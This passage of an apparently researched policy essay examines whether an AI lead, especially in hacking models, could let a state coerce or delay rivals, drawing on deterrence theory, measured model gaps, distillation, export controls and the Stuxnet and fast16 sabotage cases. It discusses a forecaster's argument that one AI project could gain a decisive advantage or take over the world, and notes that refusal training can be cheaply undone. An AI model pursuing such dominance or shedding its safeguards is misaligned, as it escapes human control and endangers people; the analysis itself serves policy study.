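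They explain the pattern by noting that a state usually knows its opponent has nuclear weapons before a crisis begins. A state that would give in to those weapons can avoid the confrontation, so the states that stay in are unusually determined. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* similarly finds that superiority gives no advantage in very unequal crises, because a much weaker state would already have yielded unless yielding threatened its existence. A surprise weapon is different because the target entered the conflict without taking it into account. Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage to matter more in such cases, including Japan's.

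A new AI capability could also come as a surprise, so the low success rates of well-known arsenals may understate what its first use could achieve. But the surprise works only once, because a rival will take the capability into account in the next dispute. The rival might well also see the demand at issue, giving up advanced AI, as a threat to its existence.

### Why the stronger side isn't obeyed

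On Schelling's account, a threat succeeds only if the rival believes it, finds obeying cheaper than refusing, and expects obedience to be worth something.

The conditions fit into one inequality. Let q be the probability that the rival suffers an attack if it refuses, s the probability that it suffers one even if it obeys, L the loss from an attack and D the cost of obeying. Refusing has an expected cost of qL and obeying one of D + sL, so the rival has reason to obey only if

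(q − s)L > D

Suppose the rival would lose 100 units from an attack and 30 from obeying. If the chance of attack is 80% when it refuses (q) and 10% when it obeys (s), it expects to lose 80 by refusing and 40 by obeying, so it obeys. If s rises to 60%, it expects to lose 90 by obeying, so it refuses, even though q is still 80%.

A more powerful weapon increases L. It may also increase s, because a state that can attack without fear of retaliation has less reason to stop after the first concession. This could help explain why powerful states, especially the United States, have the surprisingly poor record in coercive diplomacy that Sechser describes.

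The political scientist James Fearon treats this kind of problem, which he and others call a commitment problem, as a cause of war. Two states may both prefer a bargain to fighting, but if one of them will be much stronger later, it can't guarantee that it will still keep the bargain then. The other state may therefore fight, or refuse to disarm, while it still can. The problem is particularly severe when one state demands that the other give up a source of power. A rival that ends its AI programme this year, for example, will be less able to refuse another demand next year.

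The Baruch Plan put the Soviet Union in roughly that position. Stalin would have had to stop his programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs and the factories to make more. The American offer gave him little protection if Washington changed its mind. Better assurances might not have persuaded him, though, because he had other reasons for keeping foreigners out of Soviet industry.

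### Showing a weapon without losing it

A threat also requires the rival to know about the weapon. Everyone had seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and knowing about it didn't enable Soviet engineers to make a city immune. Some other military capabilities depend on secrecy. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* describes research on these by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long. Revealing such a capability lets the rival find a countermeasure, but hiding it brings no political benefit because the rival doesn't know that the balance of power has changed.

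Earlier scholars mostly expected states to hide such capabilities. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime competition will sometimes reveal them, especially when the capability could be duplicated and the adversary is unlikely to be able to counter it. Jensen considers crises instead in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, and argues that revealing a secret capability may make sense as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of nerve, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

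The typical cyberweapon is hard to reveal without making it useless. It often relies on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. If country A tells country B that it can shut down B's largest data centre, B may suspect a bluff. If A proves the claim by showing B the flaw, B's engineers repair it and the threat disappears. A could instead keep the flaw secret and use it to wreck the data centre. Hidden cyber capabilities are therefore better suited to brute force or spying than to threats.

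An AI system that keeps finding new flaws loosens this constraint. Its owner can reveal one as a demonstration because it expects to find others, which comes close to meeting Green and Long's condition about duplication. But the demonstration shows B only that A is good at finding flaws. B still doesn't know whether A can reach the computers that matter, and it can respond to the general danger by disconnecting them or using AI to search its own software for flaws. A could give stronger proof by briefly cutting the power to one site and restoring it, but that would itself be an attack and would risk retaliation.

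### The comparison with hacking models

Commentators again compared AI with the atomic bomb in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. An article in the US strategy publication War on the Rocks argued that nuclear weapons had let states coerce others without first defeating them in battle, and that Mythos could give "nearly anyone" the kind of coercive power that only the strongest governments had held. The article did not claim that the two were equally destructive.

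The first part of the comparison credits nuclear weapons with more coercive power than the record of compellence supports. The second part describes a capability that many actors would have, which is the opposite of a monopoly. The article expected open-source models, foreign programmes and others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, an estimate it attributed to Anthropic and considered optimistic. If nearly anyone can threaten a country's networks, no single state gains control over its rivals by doing so, although everyone may be less safe.

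Hackers can coerce people. The article's example is the DarkSide group, which attacked the US company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and collected a ransom. The conditions for successful coercion were all present. The company could see the damage, the ransom of about $4.4 million was small compared with the cost of a long shutdown, and extortionists who want future victims to pay have a reason to keep their side of the deal. A government told to abandon its AI programme might believe the threat just as firmly, but obeying would be an enormous sacrifice, and it would have no comparable reason to expect that one concession would be enough.

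In one respect, though, hacking is a more believable threat than nuclear attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, propose that compellent threats work better when the challenger can seize what it wants or can carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. A cyberattack that causes an outage and kills nobody might do the attacker so little harm that a government would carry it out over a moderate demand, and the target would know it. But it would also hurt the target far less than a nuclear attack, so the threat might win a small concession and still be far too weak to force a halt to AI work.

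In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, where the host brought up the four-year American monopoly, two former US officials considered how a state could use such a model. Michael Sulmeyer, who formerly ran cyber policy at the Pentagon, described a race between attackers who know of a flaw and defenders who must find it, fix it and distribute the repair. If only the attacker has the capability and the defenders don't know, he said, "it's pretty open season". Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who advises Anthropic, said he would use it for intelligence or to get into position inside networks, and that "you don't want to make a lot of noise about that".

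Neither man recommended issuing an ultimatum. Their advice fits the view that an exclusive hacking capability is more useful hidden than displayed. Anthropic, meanwhile, gave more than fifty companies access to Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software, which would gradually make the model less useful to an attacker. When the War on the Rocks article appeared, though, developers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

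### Promising not to exploit a lead

If rivals resist partly because they expect a leading state to exploit their obedience, that state might gain by reassuring them. Patell and Guest examine the hardest case, which is how the United States could convince other nuclear powers that it would never use overwhelming AI to threaten their survival. They call such a policy "restraint", and its main purpose is to keep frightened rivals from starting a preventive war.

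They see two difficulties that a sincere promise made today would not resolve, and that are less severe in ordinary diplomacy. AI could make the United States so powerful that the penalties that restrain it now would no longer matter. American intentions could also change, either because new leaders took office or because the prospect of dominance tempted the existing ones.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to compare ways of making a promise believable. An aggressive state would gain V by exploiting its advantage, but if it had publicly pledged not to, it would lose m in reputation or support. It therefore keeps the pledge only if m is at least as large as V. If V is 100 and m is 60, the state still gains 40 by breaking the pledge. Spending 60 in advance to show good faith works even less well, because the money is gone whether or not the state attacks. The state then attacks, since it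 would have a net gain of 40 if it did and a net loss of 60 if it didn't.

If the penalty m is large enough to restrain an aggressive state, both aggressive and peaceful states will make the pledge, so the rival can't tell from the pledge which kind it faces. The rival can rely only on the penalty, which must still apply after the balance of power has changed. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to do so.

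One proposal is to use a physical deposit, held in escrow, as the penalty. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host would agree to seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. The chips would stay abroad indefinitely, which avoids the problem of when to return the deposit. But a deposit that seems huge today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and that country might take the chips back by force. It would then have to attack the host at the same time as its main target, which is harder than attacking only one of them.

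A stronger option is to make the attack impossible. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that lack the dangerous capability or refuse to use it whatever their operators ask, weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, and mechanisms that would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. Each proposal has technical problems. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A weapon that fires only in self-defence must be able to detect an attack. Its owner could try to fake one in order to strike first, and an enemy could try to keep the weapon locked. A mechanism that automatically disables assets needs a detector that neither side can fool, because a false alarm could cripple a country that had not attacked.

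Rivals would also have to verify that the declared systems were harmless and that no undeclared ones existed, which could mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even then, a system with no dangerous skills of its own might help invent a weapon or build a successor without the same limits.

More modest measures are available now, though Patell and Guest don't think any would be enough alone. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, choosing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Existing legal language might not cover an attack by AI systems. One past bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such an attack might meet neither condition. A president can also limit or delay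 what most members of Congress learn about covert action, which could allow a first strike to avoid their control.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they drop the assumption that rivals are certain AI can bring dominance and that the United States would abuse it. A government that doubts either point may need only a little reassurance to decide against war. A promise that lasts a few years could be enough if the government expects to catch up.

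A state that wants to constrain its rival's AI programme has a narrower task, but in some ways a more awkward one, because the guarantees that would most reassure the rival would remove the means of attack, and the threat depends on keeping some of those means. Washington could in principle promise not to attack a rival's government and nuclear forces while still threatening its data centres, but this would do little to reassure a rival that thought its survival depended on having advanced AI.

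## How long would a lead last, and could it grow?

A rival that believes its survival depends on advanced AI will probably try to catch up, whatever the leader demands. The leader therefore has limited time to plan, approve and carry out an operation using a new capability. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, but some inventions have spread faster and others more slowly.

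### Why some inventions are easier to copy

In December 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines. It was faster than any other battleship and had far more heavy guns. Germany commissioned its first ship of the same kind, the *Nassau*, in October 1909, less than three years later. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914, but only because it kept building more of them. The new type had also reduced the value of Britain's large lead in older battleships. Germany had to pay to widen the Kiel Canal for its bigger ships, and finished the work only in 1914.

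Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, contrast this episode with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. Gilli and Gilli doubt that China had closed the gap even then. They argue that weapons have become so complex that blueprints and stolen files no longer give an imitator most of what it needs. Engineers also need experience of making thousands of parts work together, much of which comes from building earlier versions that fail.

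AI partly resembles both cases. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy all of it, which is impossible with a fighter aircraft. Training the next model is more like building the F-22, because it takes practised engineers and huge numbers of chips that few factories can make. A state that stole a rival's best hacking model would match it at once, but might fall behind again when the rival trained a better one.

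In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Innovations that require a lot of both spread slowly and give pioneers a longer advantage. Carrier warfare required expensive ships and aircraft, new kinds of training, and admirals willing to treat the battleship as secondary, and few navies mastered it. An AI hacking system is expensive to develop but cheap to run, and an intelligence agency that already employs hackers would need little reorganisation to use one. On Horowitz's account, such a system should spread quickly once others can obtain the model.

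In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that over decades, countries gain more power by spreading technologies such as electricity through the whole economy than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other powers as its factories widely adopted new machine tools. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model may have little effect on the long-term balance of power. Ding's argument is still compatible with a country whose firms were slow to adopt AI using one capability to damage a rival's data centres this year.

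### How far behind are the followers?

The most closely measured gap in AI is between closed models, which only their developers can run and modify, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used that index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

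The calculation favors the followers, because an open model could count as having caught up when it was probably still somewhat worse. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. When they instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

For example, Epoch AI gave the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

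In a contest between states, a developer's nationality matters more than whether its model is open. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

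AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. On the same test, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking, so its lag there was longer than the headline range suggests.

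AISI tested the models on only a few simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, because it did not try to tune them for the tests. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the results don't predict how soon open models will match those two.

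The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A newer measurement gives less reason to think the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the difference between their figures doesn't establish a trend.

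| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, from 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models, cyber, released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
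| GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The true gaps could be larger. Closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased, and Edwards and Emberson count only models with enough public results. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models*, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can make those models look worse than they are.

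If the public figures do understate the gap by half, a follower that appears six months behind would be about a year behind. That could be enough time for a cyberattack but not for building a missile shield, so whether a lead lasts long enough depends heavily on what its holder plans to do.

### The Chinese claim to match Mythos

Both American and Chinese developers expected others to match Mythos soon. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested open-source and Chinese developers would take six to twelve months. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, expected a Chinese model of that class before the first quarter of 2027. That would be less than nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

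The Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 has already claimed to match Anthropic's Mythos. On 24 June 2026 its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a tool for finding software flaws as "China's version of Mythos", along with a second tool for automated defence. According to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the company said its tool had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify either number.

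The confirmed flaws are about 3% of the total, and a count doesn't show how serious they are or whether the tool can turn them into working attacks. SecurityWeek quotes an outside analyst, Eugenio Benincasa, who thought 360's earlier claims, made around the time Anthropic unveiled Mythos, suggested a similar ability to discover flaws, but he was also relying on the company's own account.

Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability. His company tried to make up the difference by combining them with security experts' knowledge and automated tools. The claim may be exaggerated, but the method is plausible, and it makes any estimate of a lead that compares only models less reliable. A rival trying to match one capability can add expertise and tools to a weaker model instead of waiting for an equally good one.

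Zhou also said that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". Seeing what Mythos could do seems to have made catching up more urgent to him, somewhat as Hiroshima did for Stalin.

### Copying a model through its answers

A follower can also catch up by asking the leader's model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which the industry loosely calls distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude.

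Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much such copying helps. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Researchers had used only about 4 billion to copy much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skill. One copy, which used 32 billion parameters to produce each token, scored 72.6% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 79.8%. A copy with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so a follower can't copy a strong model into a very small one without losing much of its skill.

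Copying has other limits. It can produce a model that does well on familiar tests and badly elsewhere. Strong reasoning seems to require training in which a model learns from its own attempts, and the follower still has to build the means to run that training. The leader could also keep its best model from the public, which would leave the follower with none of that model's answers to copy.

Ideas spread even when competitors don't copy a model's answers. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. But leaders can learn from their followers too, especially when the followers publish their models.

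Chinese developers' main disadvantage is a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. The essay's guess is that copying answers can make a tenfold gap several times smaller, but not close it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how a large shortage of computing power could produce a fairly short delay. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for any given level of performance by two-thirds each year, and that a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power learns all of these methods. The rival would reach the leader's present level after about 25 months. If copying answers helped it as much as having five times the computing power, it would in effect have half as much as the leader, and the delay would fall to between seven and eight months.

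Skill can narrow the gap further. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for Z.ai's strong results is that the company is very good at what it does, having worked on the same line of models since 2021. Industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth.

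### Export controls and withheld models

The United States already tries to constrain Chinese AI without China's agreement. Since 2022 it has increasingly restricted sales of the most advanced American chips to China, which officials argue would use them to strengthen its military. These controls fit the definition of constraint well, but they don't depend on an AI capability. Their power comes from the difficulty of making the chips, which is the kind of difficulty Gilli and Gilli describe.

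Nobody has isolated the delay that the controls cause. The average Chinese lag of seven months would be a fair estimate if Chinese companies would otherwise have been level with American ones. The delay would be shorter than that if they would have been behind anyway, and longer if they would have been ahead. In its story on Qihoo 360, Reuters says the controls have kept Chinese models from catching up, but that the gap has narrowed since 2025.

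*Keeping up with the GPTs* predicts that the controls will have more effect in the next few years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese companies face both the controls and a weaker chip industry at home. Tang himself has said that the gap may be widening. According to the essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Its forecast beyond that is less certain, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through foreign data centres, and China may learn to make its own.

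This record sets a minimum that any new capability would have to exceed to be decisive. A US policy that lets China keep training models, and that China can partly evade, may have delayed it by several months. An AI system that delayed China's programme by another six months would certainly constrain it, but its effect would differ only in degree from that of the existing policy.

In June 2026 the US government tried to limit access to the models themselves. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including those in the United States. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

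The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

The ban was too short to have delayed Chinese developers by more than a few weeks, and there is no public evidence that it delayed them at all. A long ban could delay them more because it would cut off the supply of answers to copy. But the holder would also lose customers, leaving it less money for the next model. The short ban also gave Zhou an argument for developing Chinese tools. He called it proof that Washington wanted "an absolute monopoly" over the capability.

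### Could a lead grow?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead of months, the size of the measured gaps, could still be long enough to dominate rivals, because a month can matter more when technology moves faster. He assumed a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project would then gain the ability to take over the world.

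His argument starts from military history. Warships of 1860 could defeat the best fleets of 1850, and later ships, including *Dreadnought*, made those warships obsolete. He inferred from these cases that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage.

No country ever got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its machines secret, but spies and businessmen smuggled out the plans. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could guard its secrets better, since it has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy and would need to do so for only a few years. The leading project would use everyone else's published discoveries and hide its own, so it could have access to more ideas than any single competitor, even if the competitors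 together produced more.

In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equates this lead with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is only 5 to 50 years. Much of that range falls below the 30 years he thought necessary.

He later found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first.

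The leader's position is worse if most progress is public. Suppose 90% of its new ideas come from discoveries available to everyone. When the whole field speeds up, the follower needs much less time to acquire the ideas it lacks. The lead measured in months therefore shrinks sharply, even if the number of ideas separating the two grows slightly. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if one company did a large share of the important research, and suggested that 30% would probably be enough.

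A lead measured in months can grow only if the leader speeds up more than its rival. AI that automates AI research could cause this if the leader keeps it to itself. Suppose capability, measured for instance by the length of task a system can complete, doubles every four months, and the leader is six months ahead, or one and a half doublings. If the leader alone then doubles every two months for a year, it gains six doublings while the rival gains three. The leader ends the year four and a half doublings ahead, and the rival, still doubling every four months, needs 18 months to reach that level.

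While the rival's pace stays the same, the lead after t months is

L + t(R/F − 1)

where L is the starting lead in months, R the rival's doubling time and F the leader's faster one. With L = 6, t = 12, R = 4 and F = 2, this gives 18.

| What happens during the year | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
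|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 6 | 3 | 22.6 | 18 |
| Both speed up equally | 6 | 6 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Copying lets the rival double every 3 months | 6 | 4 | 11.3 | 10.5 |

Theft changes the result more than copying does. Suppose the rival is twelve months behind when it steals the leader's model halfway through the year. Its lag immediately falls to zero. If the rival can't use the model to speed up its own research, the leader is six months ahead again by the end of the year. If it can, both sides double every two months and the lead doesn't return. The leader therefore has to protect the finished model as well as its research methods.

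A reader asked Kokotajlo whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas or the lead in time. He replied that the lead in ideas might be the better measure, and that he would welcome evidence on this. In the table, when both sides speed up, the rival is only three months behind, but the leader is still 2.8 times as capable. That ratio may matter more for whether an attack works, while the lead in months may matter more for how long the leader has to act.

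Another reader distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. In that reader's view, pursuing a tall advantage takes effort away from other things, including a project's general ability to innovate. A state could push its hacking system far ahead while a rival gained on it elsewhere. That may be acceptable to a state that wants only to delay one programme.

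Rivals could also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubted this would work well, because he thought AI progress depended on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project, and might gain the decisive advantage itself.

### Is AI research speeding up?

The 18-month lead depends on the leader doubling its pace and keeping it up for a year. AI has become better at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. But rerunning someone else's experiment is easier than thinking of a good one, and the company acknowledges that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

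Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading a quarter of the work doesn't imply a comparable increase in speed, since the rest may limit the pace. If AI made a quarter of a project's steps instantaneous and the others took as long as before, the project would finish only a third faster.

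Anthropic has also not found the sustained twofold acceleration that the example assumes. If the pace rose by only a third for a year, the same formula would extend a six-month lead to ten months. That gain would matter, but a single theft could still erase it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested more directly how well AI can do research. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had increased the speed 33-fold through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further percentage point of improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. The record was already highly optimised, so the result may be a poor guide to what AI can do with a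 newer problem.

Small gains could still build on one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops through which better AI can help produce still better AI. It measures each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. The loop's overall effect depends on the product of these elasticities.

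In a simple loop with invented numbers, AI that is 10% better raises research output by 6%, and that extra output makes the AI a further 4.8% better. The next round adds about 2.3%, and later rounds add less and less, so the original 10% ends up as about 19%. The rounds shrink because the two elasticities, 0.6 and 0.8, have a product of 0.48, which is below 1. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last and the acceleration would sustain itself.

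Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that real feedback loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a METR note (2026), two of them say they studied the question to learn whether to expect AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, to grow even faster.

Their result does not exclude a growing lead. The example needs a leader that works at twice its former pace for a year, and a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could provide part of that speedup. What matters to a rival is whether the leader benefits more than it does. *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicts that frontier companies will benefit more, since they can run more copies of the best models on their own research. It says the effect may be noticeable now and will probably become much larger within a few years.

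Cunningham and colleagues also allow for narrow progress, in which AI gets better at the benchmarks used in AI research but not at broader, economically valuable work. A leader could then report impressive gains in training its models and still be little better at designing weapons or breaking into networks. In that case, an 18-month lead on research benchmarks would be worth much less to a government than it appeared.

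Outsiders have few ways to tell which is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that almost all the useful evidence is what companies choose to release, and that existing benchmarks are not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. A rival government would therefore have to guess whether the leader was six or eighteen months ahead.

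## Can AI-enabled cyberattack hold back a rival?

A government that can't tell how long its lead will last may prefer a capability it can use quickly, such as hacking. States were using software to sabotage weapons programmes long before AI could help them. Researchers have closely studied two of these tools, one that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and another that probably did.

### Stuxnet and the Iranian centrifuges

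Stuxnet was a computer virus that the United States and Israel created to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. According to Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, in Zero Day, the attackers wanted the machines to fail gradually while operators saw normal readings, so that engineers couldn't find the cause. The delay in enrichment was meant to give diplomats time to bring Iran back to negotiations.

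The operation took about two years to prepare. In November 2005, its organisers registered the internet addresses that would communicate with the virus. A test in the United States in early 2006 showed that the sabotage could work, and President Bush approved the operation. A Dutch mole installed the virus on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Nobody detected it for three years, until copies spread beyond Natanz and made other computers crash.

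The Stuxnet computer worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's Natanz plant, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). International inspectors reported that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium there fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010. But Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its monthly output of low-enriched uranium was higher in 2010 than in 2009.

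Estimates of the delay differ widely. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials thought the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) found the evidence for a serious setback circumstantial and inconclusive. She pointed out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly destroying centrifuges. In her view, the attack may even have helped Iran by showing its engineers where their plant was vulnerable.

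Output rose, but it might have risen faster without Stuxnet. Some of the centrifuge losses may have had ordinary causes, because Iran's machines were a crude design that often broke down. Even by the officials' estimate, Stuxnet delayed the programme by no more than two years, and it damaged only about a ninth of the centrifuges. Bombs have since done more physical damage, but Zero Day notes that they haven't completely eliminated the programme either.

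Lindsay (2013) argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that Stuxnet took so much work that only strong states can easily carry out such attacks, so cyber weapons slightly increase the power of the strong over the weak. If he is right, the United States could expect less from a similar attack on China than it got from Stuxnet.

### Wrong answers from working computers

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne disclosed a sabotage tool from about 2005 that left computers running normally but slightly changed the results of high-precision engineering calculations (SentinelOne, *fast16*, 2026). The following month, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed the tool's purpose. It found that the tool interfered with two commercial simulation programs, and only when they were modelling the kind of explosion that sets off a nuclear weapon.

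No government has admitted to making fast16. The best clue to its origin is a US National Security Agency file, leaked in 2017, that listed software the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer. In the entry for fast16, the agency told them there was nothing to see and to carry on, an instruction that fits an ally's tool as well as an American one. SecurityWeek reports that SentinelOne found evidence of possible American development, while according to Zero Day, the United States, Israel or another ally was probably responsible.

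The target is also an inference. David Albright, a physicist who had studied the damage at Natanz, told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran, but he couldn't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran a credible target.

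US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, whereas Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests. If the American assessment was correct, fast16 may have attacked a programme that had already mostly stopped.

Nobody knows how much delay fast16 caused, or whether its victims ever found it. Albright believes it made sound designs look like failures, so engineers wasted time and materials on a problem that didn't exist. Symantec is less sure, because the false results could instead have made failures look like successes, or looked odd to an expert.

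The tool's makers had adapted it to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and they added support for an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the new version for their strange results and went back to the old one, so the attackers adapted the tool to match. They would have needed ongoing intelligence about which software one group of engineers was using.

### Why an AI project might be vulnerable to hidden errors

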